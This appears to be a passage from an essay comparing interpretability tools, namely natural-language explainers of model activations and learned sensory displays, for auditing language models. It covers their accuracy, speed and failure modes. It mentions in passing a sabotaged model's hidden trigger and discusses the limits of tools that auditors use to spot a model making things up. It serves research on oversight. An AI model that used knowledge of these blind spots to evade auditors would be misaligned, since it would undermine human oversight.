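The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from. They conveyed the subject but lost most of the details that distinguish a true account from a similar false one. The comparison puts the explainers at a disadvantage, since each described a single activation near the end of a conversation, while auditors normally read descriptions of many tokens. The oracle was also given only a generic request to describe the text, and its activations came from a layer it wasn't trained on. Even so, a reader who trusted the details of one description would often be misled.

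It matters more whether an explainer provides information that isn't in the transcript. Denamganaï ran a model on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt to find out whether the hint had caused its answer. A linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the activations, could detect the hint's influence. The autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little information about its influence.

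Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on their version of the test improved early in training and then stopped rising. They suggest this may be because activations contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. Denamganaï's probe results suggest instead that, at least in the two models he studied, the activations contained this information but the explainers didn't put it into words.

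To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing also used a language model as a judge for the last 50 steps of training, rewarding claims that the text supported. This made verifiable claims more accurate with little loss elsewhere, but applying the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. The judge can only check claims about the text, so the method doesn't directly correct a false account of the model's reasoning. Longer training didn't reliably help either. Descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer, even as the reconstruction kept improving.

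### New words for concepts that people lack

Even an accurate explainer is limited to words people already have. In the toy network, unit 3 measures how far the combined brightness of the two pixels exceeds 1. English has no word for this, but a short phrase is enough. A direction in a large model may need a much longer phrase, or may correspond to nothing people have learned to notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that some information may be "unverbalizable", such as the hidden trigger that makes a sabotaged model misbehave.

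In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and models should share new words for human concepts that models need to learn and machine concepts that people need to learn. A good word would be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. To show that a model can learn such words, they taught a language model one word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes them more varied.

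These experiments support only half of the proposal. The new words gave people better control of the model but didn't teach them a new concept, because people already understand length and variety. The harder case is a word for something the model represents but people have no concept of.

Someone could learn to use such a word without learning the concept, because if adding it to a prompt reliably improves the answers, they only need to remember that it works. A stricter test would be to show the person new texts and ask in which ones the model represents the concept more strongly. For some of the texts, going by the closest English phrase should give the wrong answer, because otherwise the person might just be using that phrase. The listeners who sorted voices by a network's components took a roughly similar test, but they may often have relied on the speaker's sex.

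A word also can't replace the examples from which people learn its meaning. The grandmasters would probably not have found more of AlphaZero's moves if they had only heard a name for each concept. Names might still have helped them see which puzzles belonged together. Once people have learned a concept, a name lets them discuss it and compare their judgements. A sensory display could supply some of the examples, and the new word would label a pattern the user has learned to recognise.

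### Reading a description or learning a display

Descriptions can be slower to take in than a display. Anthropic's verbaliser writes about 500 tokens, or roughly 375 words, for each activation, which takes a minute and a half to read at 250 words a minute. Identifying 50 features on a display of Kimi K3 takes an estimated 49 seconds. But a reader can skim the descriptions, and software can search or summarise thousands of them.

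Running the explainer is slow too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing speed this up by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and describing the average. Averaging works for information that persists over a long passage, such as signs that a model is making something up, but it weakens signals that appear at only one token.

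Both methods lose detail, though in different ways. A score of 0.6–0.8 means the rebuilt activations miss 20–40% of the variance, and the autoencoders, like the oracles, discard an activation's overall strength. A display of a K3 layer also has to leave out a great deal, but its designer decides what to leave out and can state the rule. With a verbaliser, nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a particular sentence.

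Explainers have a clear advantage in training, because anyone can copy a finished explainer, while each person who learns a display has to practise. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model in ten hours on a single graphics processor. An autoencoder for a 27-billion-parameter model took 16 processors a day and a half, not counting the initial training on summaries. Adults who learned Braille by touch each practised for up to 90 hours. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of its original model with little loss. A completely new model would need a new explainer, but readers would not have to practise again because the explanations would still be in English.

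Written explanations make errors easier to record but harder to notice. Several people can check the same written claim against the transcript, or edit it and test the result through the reconstructor, which they can't do with what a display user feels. However, a false sentence reads as smoothly as a true one, while a display user has a chance of noticing that a pattern is unfamiliar. Practised users may still overlook small irregularities, as readers overlook misspellings. No known experiment has compared display users with readers of explanations on the same activations, and most tests of explainers have used language models as the readers.

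An auditor could also combine written descriptions with a simple signal, like the proposed Geiger counter for a few features. The signal could run on every token and flag the ones worth describing, so the auditor would read a few dozen descriptions instead of 10,000.
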